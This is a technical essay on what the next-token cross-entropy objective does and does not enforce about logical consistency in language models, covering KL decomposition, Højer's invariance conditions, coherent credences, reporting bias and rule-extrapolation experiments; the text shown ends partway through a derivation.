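# Next-token training and logic: what the cross-entropy objective enforces and what models learn from regularities in text

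## The training objective and the claim about logic

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The chatbots and coding agents of 2026 all start out as such programs. Their developers gather a very large body of text and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts that text well. Later stages add a good deal, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they mostly harness what this simpler process already produced.

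The training procedure has no built-in rules of logic. Nothing in it specifies that every dog is an animal, or that two wordings of one question should get the same answer. Trained models still write a great deal of text that follows such rules, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models copy regularities from their data, so their output resembles logic only as far as those regularities extend. Others think a program must do something like inference to predict the writing of people who reason. Both sides appeal to the training objective.

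### From text to a loss

The model takes in text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list and are each about as long as a short word or part of one. Punctuation marks can also be tokens. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a text that ends in "process of knowledge" with six tokens, two of which are commas.

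The context is the tokens that come before the one being predicted. The model converts the context into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that depend on the weights, and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one.

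Working one token at a time looks like a handicap, but on paper it costs nothing. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. This includes a distribution consisting only of valid proofs. If something keeps logic out of language models, then, it would have to be the training objective or the predictor that training produces, rather than the next-token format.

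Training looks for a low cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". Take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Do the same at every other position and average the results:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

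Here q stands for the model's probabilities, and the sum runs over all n positions in the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In examples from *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), a probability of 0.99 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0.01 nats at that position, a probability of 0.51 gives 0.67 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights with the lowest loss also make the training text as probable as possible, which is why much of the literature uses the term maximum likelihood instead.

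At each position, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is calculated the same way whether that token was true, sensible, or a typing error.

The loss also measures how compactly text can be stored. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text for someone who has the model. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this on a megabyte of English news that appeared a year after the release of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The standard compression program gzip used 3.03 bits per byte of text, the smallest Qwen3 model used 0.80, and one with 14 billion parameters used 0.60. These figures leave out the models themselves, which are vastly larger than the text. Every regularity in the news helps to shorten the file, including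 spelling, grammar, the habits of journalists and whatever logic they kept to, and the loss combines the effects of all of these in a single number.

Developers still use this measure. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka notes that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is struck by how closely it still tracks the performance users perceive.

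During training, the context is always real text. When the finished model writes, it picks a token from its own probabilities, adds that token to the context, and repeats. This difference matters for logic because small errors can accumulate. With a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 exceeds 85%. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing the two phases because a model may have learned the right next step everywhere and still go wrong over a long answer.

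### Entropy, divergence and a dog named Rex

Suppose that a context c turns up many times in the training text, with different tokens after it. Write p(y | c) for the share of cases in which the token y came next, and q(y | c) for the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss at this context is

L(c) = −Σ p(y | c) ln q(y | c)

where the sum runs over the tokens that do occur after c. Subtract and add Σ p ln p, and the expression falls into two parts:

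L(c) = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p/q)

The part on the left is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the text itself is at this point. It does not contain q, so no amount of training can change it. The part on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, and it is never negative. To see this, use the fact that ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = q/p and sum:

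−KL = Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p's add up to one and the q's to at most one. The divergence reaches zero only if q equals p for every token that occurs after c. The loss over the corpus is the average of L(c) across contexts, weighted by each context's frequency. Training can therefore lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

Suppose the words "Rex is a dog, so Rex is" appear many times in a corpus, and each ending is treated as a single token. The ending is "an animal" 90% of the time and "a cat" the other 10%.

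| Probability the model gives to "an animal" | Loss in nats | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.367 |

The loss is lowest at 0.9, the frequency in the corpus, where it equals the entropy of 0.325 nats. Logically, 0.99 is a better answer, because a dog is certainly an animal and certainly not a cat, but it gives a higher loss of 0.470 nats. The extra confidence lowers the loss slightly on the nine correct sentences and raises it much more on the faulty one. At 0.999 the loss is about as high as at 0.5, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. Lopez-Paz explains that, in general, the penalty for giving almost no probability to something that does occur has no upper limit, so a model trained on noisy data learns to hedge.

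If the two endings are swapped, so that "a cat" comes nine times and "an animal" once, the numbers in the table don't change, but the best model now gives 0.9 to "a cat". If the corpus is instead cleaned so that "an animal" follows every time, the loss falls steadily as the probability of "an animal" approaches 1, which is what a logician would want. The loss therefore neither favors nor penalizes logical validity itself.

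The formula has one term for each context and no term that compares two contexts, so inconsistency between them does not itself add to the loss. For example, "Rex is a dog, hence Rex is" and "Rex is a dog, so Rex is" count as different contexts, although they pose the same logical question. If writers make the mistake more often after "hence", the loss is lowest for a model that answers the two differently.

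### Højer's claim and its ancestors

In November 2025, Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that the training objective "does not enforce global invariances or logical implications" and at most "loosely enforces strong regularities in the data". An invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a certain way, such as when a question is reworded without changing its logical content. An example of a logical implication is that if Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal. The invariances may not be global because a model can treat alike all the wordings that its training text treats alike and still respond inconsistently to others. Højer grants that regularities hold over longer stretches of text as developers train models on longer contexts.

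The sentence is part of Højer's larger argument, based on describing language models as Markov processes, that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what they do. The point about the objective follows from the formula and does not depend on that argument.

The oldest ancestor of the next-token objective is *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory. It treated written English as the output of a source that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. Shannon used this model to generate a series of imitations of English. Random letters produced gibberish, but choosing words so that each pair was as frequent as in real English produced a sample that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". The samples resembled English over about twice the range of preceding text used to build them,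 and he concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this kind could satisfactorily represent a source such as English. He set meaning aside in the opening paragraphs as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but this was a decision about what an engineer has to measure, and he did not argue that statistics cannot carry meaning or logic.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how such forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". They reasoned that the training data consists of form alone, whereas a language pairs forms with meanings. Højer cites them, but his claim is narrower and in one way easier to defend. Bender, Gebru and colleagues were concerned with understanding and communicative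 intent, and the lack of those would not by itself rule out logic, because much of formal logic concerns form. For example, a person can infer "this is a fleem" from "all glorps are fleems, and this is a glorp" without knowing what a glorp is.

In the most recent related argument, Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, claims that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. If the training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model that answers "Berlin" is correctly following the maximum likelihood objective. The Rex corpus illustrates the same point for inference, and in both cases the model predicts the text correctly but is wrong about the world.

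### What the loss demands, what would satisfy it, and what models learn

Højer's discussion mixes claims about what the loss requires, what an ideal predictor would do, and what trained models do, which are separate questions. Besides the sentence about the objective, he writes that the invariances found in these models are statistical artefacts of the training data, not properties of the architecture or the learning objective, and that the models often violate logical consistency.

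Højer is right about what the loss enforces. The formula has no term for equivalence or entailment, and the Rex table shows a case where the logically better answer has the higher loss.

The ideal predictor is a hypothetical model that matches the distribution of the training text exactly. For a finite corpus, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives its prediction for a token as the number of times the context occurs with that token after it, divided by the number of times the context occurs. For Rex, this ratio is 0.9. But a string of 20 or more tokens seldom occurs twice in a corpus, except inside longer duplicated passages, so the ratio is nearly always 1 for whichever token came next. This predictor has therefore memorized the training text, and it is undefined for a context that never occurred, where the ratio is zero divided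 by zero. People who argue that good prediction requires inference have a different ideal in mind, one that also predicts text that the same writers have yet to produce. Whether that ideal respects logic depends largely on how regularly those writers draw the conclusions that follow from what they have said.

Real models do not reach the literal ideal, and Izzo measured the gap. He used Pythia, a family of openly documented models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because researchers can reconstruct exactly what these models trained on. He chose contexts of many lengths and frequencies from the training data and compared the models' probabilities with the next-token counts. The two matched almost perfectly for a fifth of the sample, typically code boilerplate and templates that recur thousands of times. At the other extreme, they had almost nothing in common. The phrase "there are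 some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus, so the counts put all the probability on the single token that followed it. The largest model assigned that token almost no probability and spread the rest over many others, which is a failure under the training loss but a much better guess about English.

One of Izzo's results bears directly on the inference that a model lacks a property because the loss does not enforce it. Training cuts the corpus into windows, and each prediction uses only the text back to the start of its window. The exact minimiser of that loss would therefore count a phrase only where it opens a window. Izzo compared the models with counts taken at the start of the windows, one token later, and 1,024 tokens later, and the fit was nearly identical each time. The models had learned to treat these positions alike, although the loss did not require it. This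 does not make logical invariance likely, because position is far simpler than logic and text looks much the same wherever a window begins. But it does show that what the loss enforces is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture or training method favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. All contexts share the same weights, so a change that improves one prediction also alters others, and how it alters them depends on this bias. Højer's view that the invariances come from the data and not from the architecture is therefore a separate empirical claim that does not follow from the loss formula.

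Everything so far concerns base models, which are trained only to predict existing text. The models that the public uses have also had post-training, which is further training on chosen examples, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pre-training supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Izzo, who studied only base models, likewise cites evidence that the usual post-training methods make a useful answer more likely at the first attempt without fundamentally extending what the model can reason out. Even if both are right, a reward for checked answers is a different objective from cross-entropy. It would push the Rex model from 0.9 towards 1, which further training on the original corpus would never do. A chatbot's success or failure at a logic puzzle is therefore weak evidence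 about Højer's sentence. Cleaner tests use base models, or small models whose training text the experimenters wrote.

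## What it means for a language model to respect logic

Experimenters need to define what respecting logic means before they can test a model for it. Højer gives two measurable conditions on a model's probabilities, one for differently worded sentences with the same meaning and one for conclusions that follow from premises. But even a perfect predictor of human text would fail both conditions as stated, for reasons that have little to do with bad logic.

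### Højer's two conditions

Let x be a context and t a change of wording that preserves its logical content. Write q(· | x) for the full list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens after x. The model has transformation invariance, within a tolerance ε, if for every t in a chosen set of such changes

TV(q(· | x), q(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. It is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. With ε = 0.05, no token or group of tokens may gain or lose more than 0.05 in probability when the wording changes.

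Contraposition turns "If it is raining, the street is wet" into "If the street is not wet, it is not raining". Double negation turns "It is raining" into "It is not the case that it is not raining". The two sentences in each pair are true in exactly the same situations, so a model that respects logic must assign nearly the same next-token probabilities after either one.

The other condition concerns entailment. A sentence x entails y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. A rule of inference r picks out pairs (x, y) of premises and conclusion. Modus ponens, for example, leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". A model has inferential invariance for the rule r if for every such pair

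q(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted shortfall. With δ = 0.05, a model that reads "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. So" must give "the street is wet" a probability of at least 0.95. Højer adds that this must still hold when someone rewords the premises. He defines q for single tokens, so for a conclusion of several tokens one has to multiply their probabilities by the chain rule.

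### Where the conditions break

People who look out of the window do not write "It is not the case that it is not raining". Authors of logic textbooks do, and they go on differently. Suppose that the two sentences are equally common in a corpus and that these are the shares of what comes next:

| Next token | After "It is raining" | After the double negation |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.6 |
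| "again" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "and" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "which" | 0 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance between the columns is 0.4. The ideal predictor reproduces both columns exactly, so it fails the first condition for any ε below 0.4. A model with ε = 0 must use the same list for both contexts. The best such list is the average of the two columns, and it raises the loss by about 0.20 nats at each of these positions. Strict invariance of next-token probabilities therefore conflicts with good prediction, even though this corpus contains no logical mistakes.

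The second condition fails for a simpler reason, which is that the same premises can entail many conclusions. From the context "If it is raining, the street is wet. If it is raining, the match is off. It is raining. So", modus ponens gives both "the street is wet" and "the match is off". Neither is the beginning of the other, so their probabilities sum to at most one, and they cannot both get more than one half. With n such conclusions, the best possible δ is 1 − 1/n. There is no limit to n, because every sentence A entails "B or A" for any B. Even a single conclusion is a problem, because after the model has written it, the premises are still in the context and it still follows from them. A model that met the condition exactly would keep repeating it.

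*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) uses this kind of competition between strings for probability to argue that language models must sometimes produce claims that could not be true in any situation. Any sensible assignment of probabilities to claims gives 1 to every logical truth, such as "not both Q and not Q", and there is one of these for every Q. A distribution over strings has a total of 1 to share among all of them. It also cannot give a valid next step probability 1 without giving 0 to every other continuation. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on treating the probability of a string as the model's confidence in what the string says. If the street is wet and the match is off, a model that writes "the street is wet" half the time and "the match is off" the other half never writes anything false, even though each sentence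 has a probability of only 1/2.

### Asking an explicit question

Conclusions stop competing if each gets a question of its own. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose putting "Is it the case that A?" to the model and looking at the probability of an affirmative answer. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and all the ways of disagreeing. Then they take the ratio

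b(A) = yes(A) / (yes(A) + no(A))

The ratio leaves out replies that avoid the question. If affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.54, negative ones 0.06 and evasions 0.40, then b(A) is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Philosophers call such a number a degree of belief, or credence. We can use it as a measurement whether or not the model has beliefs.

We can restate both of Højer's conditions using b(A | x), the value of b(A) when the context x comes before the question.

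- Transformation invariance: b(A | x) and b(A | t(x)) differ by at most ε, and so do the values for two equivalent wordings of the question.
- Inferential invariance: b(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ whenever y follows from x by the rule.

Under the restated conditions, a model may continue "It is raining" and its double negation in different styles, as long as it gives the same answer to "Is it raining?" after both. It can assign probability 0.99 to the street being wet and 0.99 to the match being cancelled, and it doesn't have to write either statement.

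The questions need careful wording. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether a model's answers about a label and its negation were consistent. They asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which English speakers can hear as a hint that the label is X. In one dataset, they renamed the labels yes, no and maybe to avoid asking "Is the label not no?"

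Another approach keeps the sentence-completion format. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) treat whether each possible next token is an acceptable continuation as a separate yes-or-no question. They raise a token's odds according to how many plausible rivals it has. After "A computer is not an", a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055, because many other things are not computers either. The adjustment raises this to 0.58, but gives "airplane" only 0.001 after "A computer is an". However, being acceptable is a weaker condition than being true, and the result depends on the choice of adjustment. Asking an explicit question is closer to what Højer's conditions are meant to capture.

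### What people write and what is true

The failures above all come from using the probability that someone writes a sentence as if it were the probability that the sentence is true. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula that shows what the former consists of. Leaving aside a term that separates grammatical from faulty wordings, it is

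P(string) = Σ P(string | message) · P(message)

where the sum runs over the messages a writer might want to convey. P(message) is the probability that a writer has occasion to convey the message, which is different from the probability that the message is true. It can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the faulty "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", since people on Earth seldom have several moons to write about.

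A sentence is always at least as likely to be true as any sentence that entails it, but it can be less probable as a string, and in some cases it has to be. For example, "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a dog or a wolf". Every text that begins with the longer sentence also begins with the words of the shorter one, so by the chain rule the longer string cannot be more probable. If the words "Rex is a dog" have probability 0.2 and "or a wolf" follows them once in a thousand cases, the longer string has probability 0.0002.

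Ordinary writing can also mention an event more often than something that event implies. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked up how often phrases occurred in about a trillion words of web text. Everyone who wins a race takes part in it, but "won the race" occurred 66,011 times, while "participated in", "ran in", "took part in" and "entered" the race occurred 22,512 times in total. "Won the academy award" occurred 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times, although every winner was a nominee, except for honorary awards.

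Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias and trace it to a rule of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Writers leave out what readers can work out, so entailed facts are especially likely to go unwritten. For example, someone who writes "I paid for the book" rarely adds "and then I owned it". Writers do mention exceptions, so text about a Canadian citizen is more likely to name the country of birth if it was Egypt than if it was Canada.

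A text predictor inherits this bias wherever it relies on how often phrases occur. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects that have a single typical colour. But the bias does not determine a trained model's answers. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Large models of the time, such as GPT-3, did significantly better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgments. Those models learned only from text, so they must have picked up more than how often a colour word appears next to a noun.

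Asking an explicit question does not entirely remove the difficulty, because "yes" is also a piece of text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written reports of tosses will match the reports, including any habit people have of mentioning heads more often. A model meant to guess the outcome as accurately as possible should answer "heads" every time, with probability 1. Since neither model's probability of answering "heads" is 0.6, Wagner and Abend argue for having the model state a probability in words or figures, where 0.6 is the accurate answer.

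It can matter a lot whether a model's probabilities are read from its first token or stated by the model. Suppose someone asks whether a die will land on 1, and then asks the same about each number up to 6. The best guess is "no" every time, so a good guesser gives "yes" a probability close to 0 in all six cases. These probabilities add up to almost 0, although the die must land on one of the six numbers. The answers look incoherent, but someone who knows exactly how dice work would make the same guesses. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the model is right. The two methods also give different measurements. In Li and colleagues' test, one model's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed adding up to 1 by 0.29 on average when read from the first token, and by 0.12 when the model stated them.

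The objection matters less for Højer's second condition, because if the premises are in the context and the conclusion follows from them, the best guess and the correct degree of belief are both 1.

### Coherent degrees of belief

Most sentences are neither certain nor impossible, so a full account must also cover values in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three axioms for the probabilities of sentences. No probability is negative. Every logical truth has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey these axioms, and three conditions follow:

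- Negation: b(not A) = 1 − b(A).
- Conjunction: b(A and B) is no greater than b(A) or b(B), and no less than b(A) + b(B) − 1.
- Monotonicity: if A entails B, then b(A) ≤ b(B).

The negation rule follows because "A or not A" is a logical truth and its two parts exclude each other. Monotonicity holds because if A entails B, then A and "not B" cannot both be true. Their probabilities therefore add up to that of "A or not B", which is at most 1. So b(A) + 1 − b(B) ≤ 1, which rearranges to b(A) ≤ b(B). The upper limit for conjunction is a case of monotonicity, since "A and B" entails each of its parts. The lower limit holds because b(A) + b(B) double-counts the cases where both are true, and subtracting b(A and B) once leaves b(A or B), which is at most 1. If b(A) = 0.7 and b(B) = 0.6, coherence allows any value from 0.3 to 0.6 for the conjunction.

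Both of Højer's conditions, once restated, follow from these. Equivalent sentences entail each other, so by monotonicity they have the same probability, which is transformation invariance with ε = 0. The modus ponens condition follows when "if A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to "if it is raining, the street is wet" and 0.9 to "it is raining", the conjunction condition requires it to give at least 0.8 to both together. Together they entail "the street is wet", so the model must also give that sentence at least 0.8. In general, the uncertainty of a valid conclusion, meaning 1 minus its probability, cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

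This gives a version of inferential invariance for uncertain premises. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, allows each step an extra shortfall δ and shows that the total error along a chain is at most the sum of the errors at each step. Suppose a chain starts from a certainty and has ten steps. If each step uses one further premise with probability 0.99 and falls short by at most 0.01, the final conclusion still has probability at least 0.8.

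Incoherence in a set of probabilities can be measured in money. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets priced at those probabilities to guarantee a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this to forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in a certain range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. A trader could buy the first two bets for a total of 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 0.0334. The method doesn't require knowing the stock's actual return, so it works for questions that have no answer yet.

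For the same reason, a model can be coherent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Likewise, a model that assigns probability 1 to "Rex is a cat", "Rex is an animal" and "Rex is not a dog" passes every check above, even if Rex is a dog.

### Local and global conditions

A condition is local if it concerns a single context, as each term of the cross-entropy loss does. Højer's conditions and the coherence conditions relate a model's answers in different contexts, and they hold globally only if they hold for every context.

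The ideal predictor's probabilities can be consistent within every context but inconsistent across contexts. Suppose half of the authors in a corpus believe that a certain herb cures colds and half deny it. Believers write 80% of their texts in a chatty style, and deniers write 80% of theirs in a clinical one. If someone asks in a chatty style whether the herb works, the ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. If the question is in a clinical style, these probabilities are reversed. They still add up to one in each context, even though the predictor's answer to the same question changes with style. Dragonevskiy proves that this happens whenever such authors disagree and their style is a clue to their opinion.

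Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that users choose the style of their questions freely, so their choice is not evidence about the herb. More text from the same mixture of authors would not close the gap. It would close if the authors agreed or if both groups wrote alike, so its size depends on the corpus. Whether the gap is a fault is a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people ought to be coherent because they learn from a world without contradictions, whereas a base model's task is to match text that is full of them. On their view, the demand for coherence applies only to models whose training also aims at truth. If they are right, the conditions describe how a base model behaves but don't set a standard it ought to meet.

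Checking a few statements at a time can also miss a conflict among many. For example, a model might assign probability 0.9 to each of three statements: exactly one of Ann and Bob is at home, exactly one of Bob and Carol is at home, and exactly one of Ann and Carol is at home. Any two of these can be true together, so every pair passes. But all three can't be true at once, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.7. Dragonevskiy arranges such tests in a ladder by the number of statements each one compares. The work stays manageable for any fixed number, but checking a whole set for coherence is NP-complete. No fast general method exists unless P equals NP, so neither people nor machines can be expected to complete the full check in every case.

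Checking one set of statements completely still covers only the contexts in which someone asked about them. Højer's inequalities apply to every context that fits into the model, including those that no one has ever written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ contexts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but giving the dog a new name is enough to create a sensible context that the corpus lacks. Contexts that never occur have no weight in the training loss. An experiment can refute a claim about all contexts with one counterexample, but no finite number of successes can prove it. Experiments can estimate how often a condition holds, and by how much it fails, among contexts drawn in a specified way.

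## What a low loss guarantees and what it leaves open

To see what the loss leaves open, write π(c) for the share of positions in the text at which the context is c, and L(c), as before, for the loss at that context. Then

loss = Σ π(c) · L(c)

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* treats the training data as a collection of distinct contexts, each with its own short list of tokens that can follow it.

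### One term for each context

The weights π(c) depend only on the data, because the context in training is always real text and a prediction at one position cannot change the context at the next. L(c) depends only on the probabilities the model gives after c. The loss is therefore separable, which means that a predictor with the lowest possible loss at each context also has the lowest loss overall.

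A model could be just a table, with one row of next-token probabilities for each context. Training on "Rex is a dog, so Rex is" changes only the row for that context. The rows for "Rex is a dog, hence Rex is" and for the same sentence about a dog named Fido keep their starting values until those exact wordings appear in training. The table can reach the lowest possible loss on its training text without containing anything that applies to a new dog.

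A developer could write a loss that does compare contexts, for example by adding the term

λ · (b(A | x) − b(A | t(x)))²

Here b is the degree of belief and t is the rewording from the restated conditions, and λ sets the term's weight. The term grows as the two answers differ more, so training on one wording would also put pressure on the answer to the other. Højer finds this kind of pressure missing from cross-entropy.

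Unlike a table, a real model uses the same weights across contexts, and only these shared weights can tie its answer in one context to its answer in another. A table needs separate data for every row, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the context. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies text in which each token depends only on the k tokens before it. It proves that, under some conditions on how smoothly the model's scores vary, the error of a model with shared parameters need not grow exponentially with k. The loss formula does not determine whether the shared weights end up encoding a logical rule or something cruder, because that depends on how training goes.

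### What an exact match carries over

A separable loss can still produce a logical predictor if the data are logical. If the KL divergence is zero, the model's probabilities equal the data's after every context that has nonzero probability in the data, so anything true of the data's probabilities there is also true of the model's. If writers continue "so" and "hence" in the same way, the model does too. If nobody writes "a cat" after "Rex is a dog, so Rex is", the model would give "a cat" probability zero, which softmax can approach but never reach.

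A model that predicts accurately in each context also reproduces the relations between contexts, although no term of the loss compares them. For example, if two contexts have the same next-token distribution, the model's predictions for them will be nearly the same.

Contradictions in the corpus carry over to the model in the same way. Suppose that nine in ten of the texts that discuss Ann and Bob call Ann the older, nine in ten of those that discuss Bob and Carol call Bob the older, and nine in ten of those that discuss Carol and Ann call Carol the older. The exact minimiser gives each claim a probability of 0.9. As in the earlier example about who is at home, at most two of the three claims can be true, so these probabilities are incoherent. A model that gave each claim a probability of two thirds would be coherent, but its average loss on these questions would be 0.15 nats higher. Further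 training on this corpus would push that model towards the incoherent probabilities.

An ideal predictor can also give misleading probabilities simply because its sources differ. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, works through a case with two sources of digits. One alternates strictly between 0 and 1, and the other tosses a fair coin for every digit. The predictor sees the digits but not which source is active. Suppose the digits so far have alternated, making the alternating source 90% likely. The best prediction then gives the digit that continues the alternation a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the coin is producing the digits, the correct probability is 0.5. More training data or a larger model would not help, because 0.95 is correct on average for texts that begin this way.

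Corielli then adds an outside signal, such as a retrieved document, that indicates the active source correctly with a known probability. If the signal indicates the coin and is right 80% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of the alternating source falls only from 0.9 to 0.69. The signal has to be more than 90% reliable before the coin becomes the more likely source.

This matters for logic because a premise in a prompt can have the same status as Corielli's signal. A logician takes a premise as given, but an ideal predictor of mixed text uses it as evidence about what kind of text this is and what its writer will put next. If writers in the corpus often ignored or contradicted such statements, the best prediction after one will partly ignore it too.

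### Prompts outside the support

The loss does not depend on what a model does after a context of probability zero. Two models can match the data exactly and still behave completely differently after such a context. Statisticians call this behaviour non-identifiable, because no amount of data from the same distribution can be used to tell the models apart.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this with an artificial language whose texts consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The counting rule requires as many a's as b's, and the order rule requires that no a follow a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the order rule, and no continuation can fix that, so the prompt has probability zero in the training data. A model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding "bb".

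They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on all the texts of this language up to 256 letters long. The test prompts were eight-letter strings that no continuation could make grammatical. They also trained two versions with an extra loss on how the model completed ungrammatical prompts. The extra examples always ended with one letter too many of one kind for the sabotaged version, and with equal numbers of each kind for the helped version.

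| Version | Loss on held-out text | Counting rule followed after ungrammatical prompts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Sabotaged | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Helped | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The 43.7% figure is an average over 20 runs with different random starting weights. The losses of the ordinary and sabotaged versions differ slightly, because a network with shared weights can hardly change its behaviour in one place without affecting it elsewhere. But this difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs of the ordinary version, so a developer who saw only the losses could not have known which model followed the rule.

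Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's 43.7% to inductive bias, because the loss does not depend on it. Their chance level of zero, the score of an untrained network, is too low. Of the 256 strings of eight a's and b's, 251 cannot be continued into a grammatical string. Of those, 69 already contain four of each letter, so a model that stopped at once would follow the counting rule 27.5% of the time. The ordinary model did better than that, but by much less than they report.

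In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, the same group (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to other architectures and five more languages. They measured how often each model followed the counting rule after ungrammatical prompts, and put the score for picking every token at random at 15.4%. A linear model they trained only ever ended the text, and it scored exactly 27.5%. The Transformer scored 65.7%. Three architectures that carry forward a running summary of the text, instead of looking back at each token, scored 43.8% (xLSTM), 37.6% (LSTM) and 29.6% (Mamba). The Transformer and these three had all learned the language perfectly. The Transformer extrapolated best despite having the highest loss of the four, 0.022 against 0.019.

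These scores are each model's highest during training, averaged over only five runs, and they varied widely between runs. The ranking also depends on the language. In one language, all b's come before all a's, and the number of a's must be even. When prompts broke the order, the LSTM's completed strings had an even number of a's every time, and the Transformer's did 7% of the time. The Transformer also mostly failed on grammatical prompts, so it had trouble keeping the number of a's even whether or not the order was broken. Still, its loss was only 0.002 higher than the LSTM's.

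### Near matches and average error

Real corpora contain typing errors, jokes and random strings, so perhaps every text has at least a tiny probability. If so, nothing lies outside the support, and only one distribution has the lowest loss. Reizinger and colleagues accept this. But no trained model reaches the minimum exactly, so the important question is what follows from a loss close to it.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance:

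TV ≤ √(KL / 2)
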